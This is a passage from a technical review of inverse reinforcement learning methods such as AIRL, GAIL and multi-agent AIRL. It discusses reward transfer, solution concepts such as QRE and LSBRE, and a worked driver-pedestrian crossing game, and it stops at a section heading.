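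Tucker and colleagues reduced the problem by training the discriminator on policy samples from several rounds, keeping the scale of the rewards steady and compressing the images. On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, the learned policy performed almost as well as the demonstrator. On Enduro, the improved versions scored some points, but the demonstrator scored over 400. The policy learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. These scores come from the policy trained alongside the reward, so they do not test transfer, but a reward from a run like the one on Enduro is unlikely to be close to the true one.

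The recovered reward can also be wrong because the discriminator forgets what poor behaviour looks like. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), Luo, Cao and Yu saved GAIL's discriminators throughout a Half-Cheetah run and tested them on data from policies of varying skill. Early discriminators identified poor behaviour well. The final one, recently trained against only skilled imitations, gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour.

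Luo and colleagues then trained new policies under 20 different strengths of gravity. After each update, they checked whether the learned reward ranked two successive policies in the same order as the true reward. Random guessing would match the true order about half the time. State-only AIRL matched it 57% of the time on the ant, 56% on a one-legged hopper, 61% on a two-legged walker and only 29% on Half-Cheetah.

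Their own method, DARL, agreed 91% to 94% of the time. It averages the rewards from discriminators saved during training, to retain what was learned early on. It also converts states and actions into codes that carry as little information as possible about the next state, which makes it harder for the reward to encode the old dynamics. Unlike state-only AIRL, it lets the reward depend on actions. However, the result depends heavily on the strength of this filter, since too little filtering leaves the old dynamics in the reward and too much discards useful information. Researchers can check a setting against the true reward for simulated robots, but not for pedestrians, whose true reward is unknown.

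Zhang and colleagues trace some of AIRL's poor transfer results to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Many researchers had replaced the original one with soft actor-critic, which improves imitation but gives the policy a bonus for random choice. According to their proof, this adds the term

γα E[log π(a′|s′)]

to the learned reward, where α is the weight of the bonus. The term depends on the demonstrator's policy and hence on the old dynamics. Their repair is to learn the reward with another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and to use soft actor-critic only for training the new policy. They tested this on three changes of maze and two altered ants, with five runs each. It came close to training on the true reward, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly.

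The proof assumes a demonstrator who maximises only reward and a learner who also values randomness. If both gave randomness the same weight, the extra term would cancel, so the underlying problem is a mismatch between the demonstrator and the model. With human data, nobody knows the right weight. The repair may not be enough in general either, because Luo and colleagues also used PPO and still found that state-only AIRL did badly under changed gravity.

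### Mixed demonstrators and imperfect simulators

Recordings of people usually pool many individuals, whose habits can influence the recovered reward. If most of the filmed drivers are commuters who keep to one lane, the reward may favour the lane itself. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, tried to prevent this by keeping the groups of demonstrators separate. Their method adds a penalty whenever rescaling the discriminator's output would improve the fit to one group. The reward should then rely on features that explain every group's behaviour equally well.

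The table gives average scores on the true reward over five runs for new policies trained on the learned rewards after the robots' body masses were changed. It includes an ordinary smoothness penalty for comparison.

| Task | Demonstrator | Plain AIRL | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
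| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Plain AIRL failed almost completely on the walker and the hopper. The invariance penalty improved all five results, but on the walker, the hopper and Half-Cheetah the smoothness penalty achieved most or all of the same gain. Much of the problem on those three tasks was therefore probably ordinary overfitting rather than confusion between demonstrators. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalties separately for each task, and they learned the rewards with soft actor-critic, which may explain part of plain AIRL's failure. Their demonstrators differed only through random noise in their actions, whereas real drivers differ more systematically.

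An inaccurate simulator is another source of error, because the demonstrator then acted under different dynamics from the learner. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculated how much this can cost a learner that uses maximum causal entropy IRL. The loss of performance is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest size of the true reward and d measures the difference in dynamics. To find d, one adds up the differences in probability over all next states and takes the worst case over states and actions.

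Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator is wrong by one percentage point about whether a pedestrian steps out. Then d is 0.02, because the probabilities of the two outcomes are each off by 0.01. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible return of 10. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the largest possible return is 100. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss reaches it in some environments. For a patient demonstrator, even a small error in the simulated pedestrian could therefore spoil the inference.

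### AIRL against newer methods

Recent results give the state-only form some support. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested several methods on Arctic shipping by freezing each learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. With the unrestricted AIRL reward, the new policies reached held-out destinations in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random choice. AIRL with a state-only reward and a shaping term did best, at about 81%. A newer variant that adds a hidden context variable reached 59.2%, no better than unrestricted AIRL.

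GAIL's frozen classifier reached 61.7% in the same test, though with much more variation between runs. In theory, a fully trained classifier contains no information, so this one was presumably not fully trained. The newer variant's own policy reached the destinations only 4.2% of the time, but a new policy trained on its reward reached them 59.2% of the time, so a method can imitate poorly and still learn a usable reward. The test changed where the ships were going rather than how they moved, so it provides weaker evidence about new dynamics.

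With human players, the weak point is the assumption about how they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares standard AIRL with a version whose planners look only a limited number of steps ahead, using recordings of 52 people playing a pedestrian-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. The new version learns one reward shared by several planners that look different distances ahead, then fits a rule for how much weight each planner gets in each state. On scenes held back from training, its most likely action matched the player's 64.7% of the time in the crossing game and 71.8% in the overtaking game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard AIRL.

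Kim and colleagues removed the shaping term because shaping terms cancel only for someone who counts all future rewards, an unstated assumption of the 1999 theorem. If a person looks h steps ahead, the sum still contains γʰΦ for the last state they consider, and this can change their choice. In the corridor, someone who looks one step ahead sees a gain of 9 for going right and ignores the later loss. Without a shaping term, the reward Kim and colleagues learned lacks AIRL's protection against changed dynamics, and they tested it only on new scenes from the same games. The gain in accuracy is evidence for a better model of how people plan, but it does not show that the reward is closer to the true one. The reward agreed with the one that standard AIRL learned.

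Another approach is to change the environment while demonstrations are still being collected. Someone in the corridor who enjoys pressing "right" will keep pressing it after the wall goes up, while someone who wanted to reach B will stop. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if their dynamics differ enough. This works for rewards that depend on actions as well as states.

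The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then estimates which parts of the reward remain uncertain and requests the next demonstration in the environment expected to reduce that uncertainty most. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator's level of randomness is known and that the same preferences apply everywhere. A driving simulator lets researchers choose environments in this way. A town that removes its road markings provides a natural experiment, but the change may also alter who uses the crossing.

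### Courtesy, effort and retaliation

Viano and colleagues defend state-only rewards by arguing that an action's quality depends on the dynamics. Turning the wheel left is good on one road and bad on another, so a reward for turning left should not carry over. This argument is convincing when actions are only means to an end, but in social behaviour people often care about the actions themselves.

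A driver may wave a pedestrian across simply to be polite, but the wave itself changes no positions or speeds, so a state-only reward can value it only for what follows, such as the pedestrian crossing sooner. Similarly, running takes effort, which affects a pedestrian's reward separately from where they end up. Retaliation depends on both an action and what the other person did before it. If a driver speeds up to frighten someone who has just stepped out without looking, a state-only reward may represent this as a preference for high speed near pedestrians, and the model would then predict aggression towards everyone.

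Including the latest action in the state lets a state-only reward depend on that action, but it can break decomposability, the condition that made the reward recoverable. For example, a car's present position and speed, together with its last acceleration, usually reveal where it was a moment ago. Two such states with different predecessors cannot both follow from one common state, so no chain links them.

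Economists have long handled rewards that depend on actions with a different assumption, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The analyst picks one "anchor" action and assumes that its reward is known in every state. At a crossing, the anchor might be standing still, with a reward of zero. But a pedestrian who stands still while a driver waits may feel awkward or rude, so the true reward may be negative. Its value depends on what the pedestrian thinks the driver expects. In a game, the players' expectations of each other also create ambiguities that do not exist for a single decision-maker.

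## What must be assumed about how people respond to each other?

A driver approaching a crossing has to guess what the pedestrian will do, while the pedestrian makes the same guess about the driver. A small game shows how these guesses affect the inferred rewards. Each player either goes or yields, and they play only once. Their payoffs are as follows, with the driver's first:

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
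|---|---:|---:|
| Driver goes | −4, −4 | 2, 0 |
| Driver yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player most prefers to go while the other yields, and a collision is much worse than any delay. Real drivers and pedestrians would have different payoffs, but using the same payoffs for both keeps the arithmetic short.

### Why single-agent inference breaks

A single-agent method tests a candidate reward by checking whether the recorded behaviour earns more than the alternatives would, so it has to predict what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. If the analyst has made pedestrians part of the environment, the method assumes they go equally often whatever the driver does. If they go a third of the time, a driver who always went would average 2 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 0, and one who always yielded would average 0.67. But real pedestrians would soon learn to wait for a driver who never yields,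 and going would then earn nearly 2. The comparison is wrong because the environment changes with the driver's behaviour.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, worked out what a single-agent method is really estimating in such a game:

r̄(s, a) = Σ π_other(b|s) r(s, a, b)

The sum runs over the other player's actions b, so r̄ is the true reward averaged over the other player's policy. For the driver, it is 0 for going and 0.67 for yielding. These two averages combine the driver's four payoffs with the pedestrians' habits, and an analyst cannot separate the payoffs from the habits. If pedestrians started going two thirds of the time, the correct averages would be −2 and 0.33, even with the driver's preferences unchanged.

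Lin and colleagues compared a single-agent method with one that modelled both players in a simulated soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They supplied both players' complete policies, so the single-agent method had the right transition probabilities. Even so, its estimated rewards were much further from the true ones than the two-player method's. When players could also shoot, the single-agent method failed to recover how likely they were to score from each square. In such a game, the opponent's choices are also evidence about what the first player stands to win, and a single-agent method ignores that evidence. However, the two-player method had an advantage because it was designed for the kind of equilibrium that the simulated players were in.

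Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, used a simulated hunt with two predators and one prey on a grid to compare their multi-agent method with a version that left out the players' effects on each other's rewards. The policies implied by the simplified version were at least 100 times further from the observed ones than those implied by the full method, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, add that the variance grows with the number of agents, which makes the true objectives harder to learn.

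### Replay and shared control

The simplest solution is to replay the other person's recorded actions, whatever the modelled driver does. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, note that two earlier driving studies inferred rewards this way, treating other people as moving obstacles that do not react. The analyst can then estimate each person's reward separately, without modelling how the other person decides.

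Replaying a pedestrian's recorded movements removes the driver's influence on the pedestrian. Some drivers edge forward to make a pedestrian wait. A replayed pedestrian never waits in response, so the method has to attribute the edging to something else, perhaps a liking for being close to people. Replay also gives the modelled driver knowledge of what the pedestrian will do, which the real driver lacked. If a driver brakes because a pedestrian might step out, and the pedestrian then stays on the kerb, the braking appears to have no purpose.

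Muench and colleagues tested replay on 2,000 simulated walks by two agents who respond to each other. Each agent's reward had separate weights for reaching a goal, taking small steps and coordinating its steps with the other agent's. The table compares the true weights with those a single-agent method recovered in three runs.

| Weight | Agent 1, true | Agent 1, recovered | Agent 2, true | Agent 2, recovered |
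|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching the goal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Small steps | 1.50 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Coordination | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 2.04–2.06 |

The estimated weights shrank by different factors. The first agent's estimated weight on coordination was 78% of its true value, while its estimated weight on the goal was only about 62%. An analyst would therefore misjudge how much of one the agent would give up for the other. Equal shrinkage would have been fairly harmless, because it would only have made the agents look more random than they were. The researchers' own two-agent method recovered all six weights correctly, but this was an easy test because the same model had generated the walks.

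Another way to avoid modelling the game is to assume that a single controller directs all the agents. Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues introduced the multi-agent problem in this form in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They simulated four traffic signals, inferred a reward for each from its behaviour, and had a central controller maximise a weighted sum of those rewards. With equal weights, the inference split into four single-agent problems. The resulting controller eventually managed traffic better than the hand-written rules it had learned from. This approach suits signals that belong to one city, but a driver and a pedestrian have no common controller and may want different things.

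Whether agents are assumed to share a controller affects the inferred rewards even when average behaviour is the same. Muench and colleagues simulated agents with shared and separate controllers, and the average paths were nearly identical. But with a shared controller, one agent could compensate for the other's deviations, so their actions varied 1.9 times as much as with separate controllers. Applied to these coordinated paths, the method for separate agents recovered weights about half as large as the true ones, because it attributed the coordinated variation to carelessness.

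### Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

An analyst who does model both players needs a solution concept. The main candidates differ in what each player knows about the other.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs. Each player knows the probabilities of the other's actions, but not which action the other will take. The crossing game has three such equilibria. In two of them, one player always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both players choose at random. If the other player goes with probability p, going is worth 2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p on average, and yielding is worth 1 − p. These are equal when p is 0.2, so in this equilibrium each player goes 20% of the time, and they both go and collide 4% of the time.

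In a Nash equilibrium, players never make mistakes. If the driver always goes and the pedestrian always yields, a recording in which both stop has probability zero. Even in the equilibrium where players act randomly, they choose only among actions that are equally good. Yu and colleagues therefore consider the concept unsuitable for learning from imperfect demonstrators.

A correlated equilibrium adds a signal, such as a traffic light. Each player sees their own instruction, knows what it implies about the other's, and gains nothing by disobeying. At the crossing, the light could show "go" to one player and "yield" to the other, with the roles assigned at random. Obeying "go" earns 2 instead of 1, and obeying "yield" earns 0 instead of −4, so both obey and they never collide. Yu and colleagues note that many simple ways of adapting to other people also lead to correlated equilibria, so no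 actual light is necessary. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' signals are independent.

Many other signals would also work. For example, a faulty light might show green to both players on one occasion in nine and otherwise to one of them at random. A player shown green would then face a 20% risk of collision, just low enough to make obeying worthwhile. Correlated equilibrium is therefore consistent with any collision rate from zero to 11%, and it does not determine how probable a given recording is.

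Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, derived definite predictions from correlated equilibrium in one-shot games. They used regret, the average amount a player could gain by changing their behaviour, for example by going whenever the signal is to yield. Behaviour with no regret is a correlated equilibrium, but real players may have some regret. They therefore required their prediction to have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the true reward weights are. Of the predictions that meet this condition, they chose the one with the highest entropy, as in maximum entropy IRL.

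One test of the method simulated a rush hour in which seven drivers each choose among four routes, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The method was close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, whereas counting outcomes took about 10,000 observations to overtake it. It also predicted outcomes better than logistic regression after a new highway opened, with a prediction error (log loss) of 3.09 compared with 4.18. The true probabilities gave a log loss of about 2.7.

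### Quantal response equilibrium

People do not follow Nash equilibrium closely, even in simple experiments. In an extended version of *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) analysed 30,000 observations of students deciding whether to enter a market that paid less as more people entered, and found that Nash equilibrium described their behaviour poorly. When expected payoffs were the only input, their regret-based model predicted the students' decisions better than logistic regression. Adding summaries of earlier rounds improved both models and narrowed the gap, with logistic regression ahead when there was little data. Much of what looked like strategic reasoning may therefore have been a reaction to recent results.

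Waugh and colleagues had clearer success with records of six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in Texas. Their model did 6.3% better than a baseline that ignored local conditions, while single-agent IRL did 4.3% better. The model's whole advantage came from predicting which chain would act in a given quarter, as it was no better at predicting whether any chain would.

*Is Equilibrium in Transport Pure Nash, Mixed or Stochastic?* compares three kinds of equilibrium using three laboratory experiments on congestion. Pure Nash equilibrium, which has no randomness, explained the choices poorly. Mixed Nash equilibrium came closer to the average choices but did not predict how much they varied. Stochastic equilibrium, in which people misjudge their costs, predicted both the average and the variation. The estimated noise was greater in larger groups and when costs were more complicated, which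 suggests that the rationality parameter λ depends on the situation as well as the person.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) builds such noise into the game:

π_i(a) = exp(λU_i(a)) / Σ exp(λU_i(a′))

Here U_i(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a, given the other player's probabilities. A player in a QRE knows how often the other makes each choice, mistakes included, but does not know what the other will do this time. Muench and colleagues' two-agent method makes nearly the same assumption, because each agent averages over what the other might do.

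At the crossing, going is worth 1 − 5p more than yielding, so when λ is 1 the symmetric QRE solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 5p)))

In the solution, each player goes with probability of about 0.336. Both therefore go at the same time in 11.3% of plays, nearly three times as often as in the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, because noise makes each player go more often than is wise.

There are also two lopsided QREs, in which one player goes about 60% of the time and the other about 12%. To calculate the probability of a recording, an analyst has to decide which equilibrium the players were in. Chen and colleagues extend QRE to a class of Markov games and give a condition that guarantees there is only one equilibrium, but not every game satisfies it.

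### Responding to the other's actual action

Yu and colleagues took a different approach for MA-AIRL, the multi-agent version of AIRL. They pointed out that Nash, correlated and quantal response equilibria are all defined by conditions that a solution must satisfy, which do not directly give the probability of a recording. Their logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE) instead describes a process. The players revise their choices in turn, each responding noisily to the other's current action:

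P(a_i | a_j) = exp(λr_i(a_i, a_j)) / Σ exp(λr_i(a′, a_j))

The driver responds to the pedestrian's current action, the pedestrian responds to the driver's new choice, and so on. The logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE) is the long-run share of time the pair spends in each combination of actions. This definition covers one-shot encounters, and MA-AIRL extends it to encounters with many steps.

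Suppose λ is 1. If the pedestrian yields, the driver compares 2 with 1 and goes with probability 0.73. If the pedestrian goes, the driver compares −4 with 0 and goes with probability 0.018. The pedestrian follows the same rule. One particular player going alone is therefore e¹, or 2.72, times as likely as both yielding. Both going is e⁻⁴, or 0.018, times as likely as one going alone. The four outcomes have these relative weights:

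- both yield: 1
- only the driver goes: 2.72
- only the pedestrian goes: 2.72
- both go: 0.05

Dividing by their total, 6.49, gives probabilities of about 0.15, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.008.

The table compares the predictions for the same payoffs.

| Solution concept | What a player knows about the other | Each player goes | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Both go |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nash, random choice | Exact probabilities | 20% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
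| Correlated, with a working light | What their own signal implies | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Symmetric QRE | Probabilities, including mistakes | 34% | 45% | 44% | 11.3% |
| LSBRE | The actual action | 43% | 84% | 15% | 0.8% |

LSBRE players go more often than QRE players but collide only about a fifteenth as often, because they respond to the other player's actual action rather than only to its probability. Making players more careful by raising λ would not close this gap. As λ grows without limit, the symmetric QRE approaches the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, where 4% of encounters end in a collision, while in the LSBRE exactly one player goes every time.

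LSBRE cannot literally describe a single simultaneous choice, because two people cannot each wait to see what the other has decided. It makes more sense as a summary of a brief negotiation in which people slow down, make eye contact or step back. LSBRE therefore seems better suited to a slow, open crossing, while QRE seems better suited to a driver leaving a blind driveway. Both concepts assume that players judge each other correctly, but people who think only a step or two ahead may not.

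LSBRE's turn-taking process is a form of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that updates one variable at a time. When the players' payoffs differ, there may be no joint distribution that matches all of their response rules. In the crossing game, one joint distribution matches both players' rules exactly, but none would if a collision reduced the pedestrian's payoff by 40 and the driver's by 4. The process would still settle into a long-run pattern, but its conditional probabilities would no longer exactly match those in the formula. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the discrepancy is small when the response rules come from a large enough dataset.

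### When the analyst assumes the wrong concept

Suppose the players are in the LSBRE, but an analyst assumes the symmetric QRE. The analyst knows every payoff except the collision payoff, and chooses that one to match the observed collision rate of 0.8%. In a QRE, such a low rate requires each player to go only about 9% of the time, which implies a collision payoff of about −37 instead of the true value of −4. The fitted model also predicts that both players will yield in 83% of encounters, but they actually do so in 15%.

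The opposite mistake is just as serious. Suppose the players are in the symmetric QRE, but an analyst assumes LSBRE and sorts the recordings by one player's action to see how often the other goes. The other player goes in 34% of the recordings in both groups, because neither player could see what the other would do. The analyst concludes that going is worth 0.68 less than yielding in either case, when it is actually worth 1 more if the other player yields and 4 less if the other player goes. The analyst would therefore infer that people dislike going even when the way is clear and hardly mind collisions. Replay makes the same error in this game because it also treats the other player's action as known in advance.

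Two-player zero-sum games avoid part of the problem because their minimax equilibrium is unique, which helped early work such as *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014). Lin, Adams and Beling then developed separate methods for five solution concepts, including cooperation and particular kinds of Nash and correlated equilibrium, in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2018). They tested four of the methods on two small grids where two agents walk to their goals.

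When the agents played a Nash equilibrium and the method assumed the right kind, the error in the recovered rewards was zero. Single-agent IRL had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, on rewards scaled from 0 to 1. When the agents were cooperating, modelling both players with the wrong assumption was worse than ignoring one of them. An older multi-agent method that assumed Nash equilibrium had errors of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for single-agent IRL.

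Players' actions can give some evidence about the solution concept, so Lin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that an analyst must know it beforehand because the actions do not reveal it. Under Nash equilibrium and QRE, players choose independently in any given state. If recordings show that one player tends to yield exactly when the other goes, something is coordinating them, though it may only be one player waving the other through, which the camera missed.

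If every combination of actions occurs at least sometimes, the recorded actions alone cannot rule out LSBRE. An analyst can set each player's payoff for a combination to the logarithm of how often that player chose their action given the other's. The LSBRE for those payoffs then reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, even if the players never saw each other. An analyst who assumes LSBRE therefore needs separate evidence that the people could see and respond to each other.

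## How does multi-agent AIRL learn a reward for each person?

MA-AIRL (Yu et al., 2019) fits a separate reward to each player. It assumes that the players are in a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). A table of payoffs was enough to describe the one-shot crossing game, but real encounters last many seconds, and what people do now affects what they can do next. LSBRE therefore first has to be extended to sequences of decisions.

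### Working backwards from the last step

Yu and colleagues assume that an encounter has a fixed number of steps. At the last step nothing follows, so the players respond to their immediate rewards, as in the one-shot game. At earlier steps they respond to action values:

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + E[Q_i(s′, a′) + H_i(s′)]

Here a stands for everyone's actions together, s′ is the next state, and a′ is everyone's actions in that state. H_i is the entropy of player i's own next choice, the same bonus for randomness as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Q_i at one step depends on how everyone behaves at the next, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step the players take turns as in the one-shot game, with Q_i in place of the payoff.

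Suppose the crossing game has two rounds. If both players yield in the first, they earn nothing in that round and play the original game in the second. Any other outcome ends the encounter with the usual payoffs. When the rationality parameter λ is 1, reaching the second round is worth 1.33 to each player, of which 0.96 is expected payoff and 0.37 is the entropy bonus. Both players therefore yield in 20% of first rounds, compared with 15% in the one-shot game. Without the bonus, the figure would stay at 15%, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that players like to keep their later choices random.

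Yu and colleagues also prove that, in an LSBRE, the driver responds like a single agent in maximum causal entropy IRL if we hold the pedestrian's behaviour fixed and count the pedestrian's current action as part of the driver's situation. The same holds for every player, so a program can reuse AIRL's method for each one.

### One player's choice at a time

Maximum likelihood requires the probability of each recorded combination of actions under the current rewards. LSBRE defines this probability as the long-run result of a repeated process, so there is no general formula for it. A program could solve for it numerically when two players have two actions each. But seven drivers with five actions each have 78,125 combinations in every state, and the program would have to repeat the calculation whenever it changed the rewards.

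Yu and colleagues instead use pseudolikelihood, an approximation that Besag introduced in 1975. It replaces the joint probability with a product:

P(a₁, …, a_N | s) ≈ P(a₁ | a_−1, s) × … × P(a_N | a_−N, s)

where a_−i means the actions of everyone except player i. Each factor is a logistic formula whose sum covers only one player's own actions.

In the one-shot game, the driver goes with probability 0.73 when the pedestrian yields, and the pedestrian yields with probability 0.98 when the driver goes. The pseudolikelihood of this outcome is the product of these, 0.72, although its true probability is 0.42. The pseudolikelihoods of all four outcomes add up to 1.51, so they are not probabilities. But with enough data of the right kind, the rewards that maximise them also maximise the true likelihood.

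To adjust the driver's reward, the program takes the recordings in which the pedestrian yields and compares how often real drivers go with how often the current reward predicts they will. If real drivers go 73% of the time and the prediction is 60%, the program raises the reward for going when the pedestrian yields. It does the same for the recordings in which the pedestrian goes, and then for the pedestrian's choices, until the predictions match the recordings.

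These comparisons show that the driver gains 1 by going when the pedestrian yields and loses 4 by going when the pedestrian goes. They do not show how much the driver minds the pedestrian going, because adding the same amount to both of the driver's payoffs when the pedestrian goes would not change the driver's choices. Longer encounters can provide some evidence of this, for example if drivers give up time to edge forward and make pedestrians wait.

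### What the consistency theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows, the pseudolikelihood equations almost certainly have a solution close to the maximum of the true likelihood. They assume that the recordings are independent samples from the LSBRE of some unknown rewards, and that the choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward parameters. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this solution, or that only one reward function reaches the maximum.

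The theory also assumes that the demonstrators' policies form a unique LSBRE. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) lists this as a restriction of MA-AIRL. Uniqueness is easy to satisfy when λ and the number of actions are finite, because every player then has some chance of choosing every action and the turn-taking process settles into the same pattern wherever it starts. It is much harder to be sure that people play an LSBRE at all.

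The proof relies on a further condition that the theorem does not state, which is that the conditional probabilities in the data must match the players' response rules. They do match if all players share one reward, and in the original crossing game. But suppose a collision has a payoff of −40 for the pedestrian and −4 for the driver, and the pedestrian always revises last. The pedestrian will almost never go when the driver is going, so the recordings will contain almost no collisions. Pseudolikelihood estimation treats their absence as the result of both players' choices, so it puts the driver's collision payoff at about −40, ten times too severe. Yu and colleagues cite reassuring research, but it concerns response rules learned from data, and the rules that follow from people's own preferences need not be consistent with one another.

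### The training loop

MA-AIRL has a discriminator for each player:

D_i(s, a) = exp f_i(s, a) / (exp f_i(s, a) + q_i(a_i|s))

where q_i is player i's learned policy. As in the full version of AIRL, f_i contains a reward term and a shaping term:

f_i = g_i(s, a) + γh_i(s′) − h_i(s)

Player i's policy maximises the average of f_i(s, a) − log q_i(a_i|s). For a driver and a pedestrian, the program trains two policies, two reward estimates and two shaping functions. Yu and colleagues first fit each policy to the recordings with behaviour cloning, which reduces the exploration needed. The program then repeats AIRL's training loop, but runs all the policies together in the simulator and updates every player's discriminator and policy in each round.

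Unlike a replayed recording, the simulated pedestrian can react to the simulated driver. However, both policies are still learning, so a driver policy that practises with a poorly trained pedestrian gets misleading feedback, as does the driver's discriminator. To partly compensate, each player's estimate of future reward can use the other players' observations and actions during training, although the policies cannot use this information.

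In the equations in Yu and colleagues' paper, f_i takes everyone's actions as input, but in the pseudocode it takes only player i's own. The difference would be serious in the one-shot game. Each player goes 43% of the time, so a reward based only on the player's own action would make going worth 0.29 less than yielding, whatever the other player does. Going is actually worth 1 more than yielding if the other player yields, and 4 less if the other player goes. With short time steps the loss is probably smaller, because the positions and speeds in the state show what the other person has just done.

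### Multi-agent GAIL

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with multi-agent GAIL, which Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Multi-agent GAIL also trains a classifier for each player, but its theory starts from Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues write the equilibrium as a set of constraints, one for each way a player might gain by deviating, and then turn the constraints into penalties. With suitable penalty weights, the total penalty equals what the players would gain by deviating one at a time while the others behaved as demonstrated. Learning a reward then means finding one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats all such deviations by a wide margin.

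The derivation assumes that the learned rewards have only one equilibrium, but the crossing game has three Nash equilibria. Conversely, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single Nash equilibrium can fit many reward structures, some of which would change the kind of game being played.

In practice, multi-agent GAIL learns policies that match how often each player takes each action in each state. Like single-agent GAIL, it doesn't recover a reward that the analyst can study. The analyst can still use prior knowledge of how the players' rewards are related, because there are separate versions for rewards that are shared, opposite or possibly unrelated.

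Song and colleagues tested the shared-reward version on simulated two-legged robots that carry a long plank together. The demonstrations used flat ground and heavy loads, while the test used bumpy ground and lighter loads. Cloned policies failed 39.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for multi-agent GAIL. Multi-agent GAIL was allowed to train in the new environment, so its lower failure rate shows that it can adapt its imitation with practice but doesn't show that it had learned a transferable reward.

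### Policies that act independently

In MA-AIRL's theory, each player chooses in response to the others' current actions. But the learned policies q_i(a_i|s) depend only on the state, so in each state the players act independently. We can work out the consequences for the one-shot crossing game, assuming that f_i takes everyone's actions and that training runs to completion.

For any pair of policies, the best discriminator for player i has

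exp f_i(a) = P_data(a) / q_−i(a_−i)

where P_data(a) is how often the combination a occurs in the recordings and q_−i is the other player's policy. If we hold the pedestrian's action fixed, the denominator is the same whether the driver goes or yields. The difference in f_i between going and yielding therefore depends only on the recordings, and it equals the true difference in payoffs, 1 or −4. The learned reward is right in this respect.

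The learned policies do not reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour. Each policy maximises f_i averaged over what the other player might do, plus an entropy bonus, so together they learn to play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), whereas the demonstrators were in an LSBRE. In the symmetric QRE, both players go in 11.3% of encounters, compared with 0.8% in the recordings. Training is unlikely to stay there, because small differences between the two policies tend to grow. It would more probably end in a lopsided QRE, where one player goes much more often than the other and both go in 7% of encounters. A town that used these policies to estimate accidents would get about nine times the true number, and would wrongly conclude that one side usually goes first.

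The gap narrows when the simulation uses short time steps. If the state updates ten times a second, a policy can respond to what the other person did a tenth of a second ago, so the players can coordinate through the state. The gap remains wide when people coordinate through signals the state leaves out, such as eye contact.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, criticise MA-AIRL and multi-agent GAIL for assuming that agents act independently. In their method, CoDAIL, each agent predicts the others' actions and responds to its prediction. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) adopts the same idea and argues that ignoring dependencies between agents also makes training unstable. But because each CoDAIL agent responds to its own prediction, two agents in the same state still act independently. The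 predictions may help them choose better but cannot ensure that exactly one of them goes.

### Rewards that depend on actions

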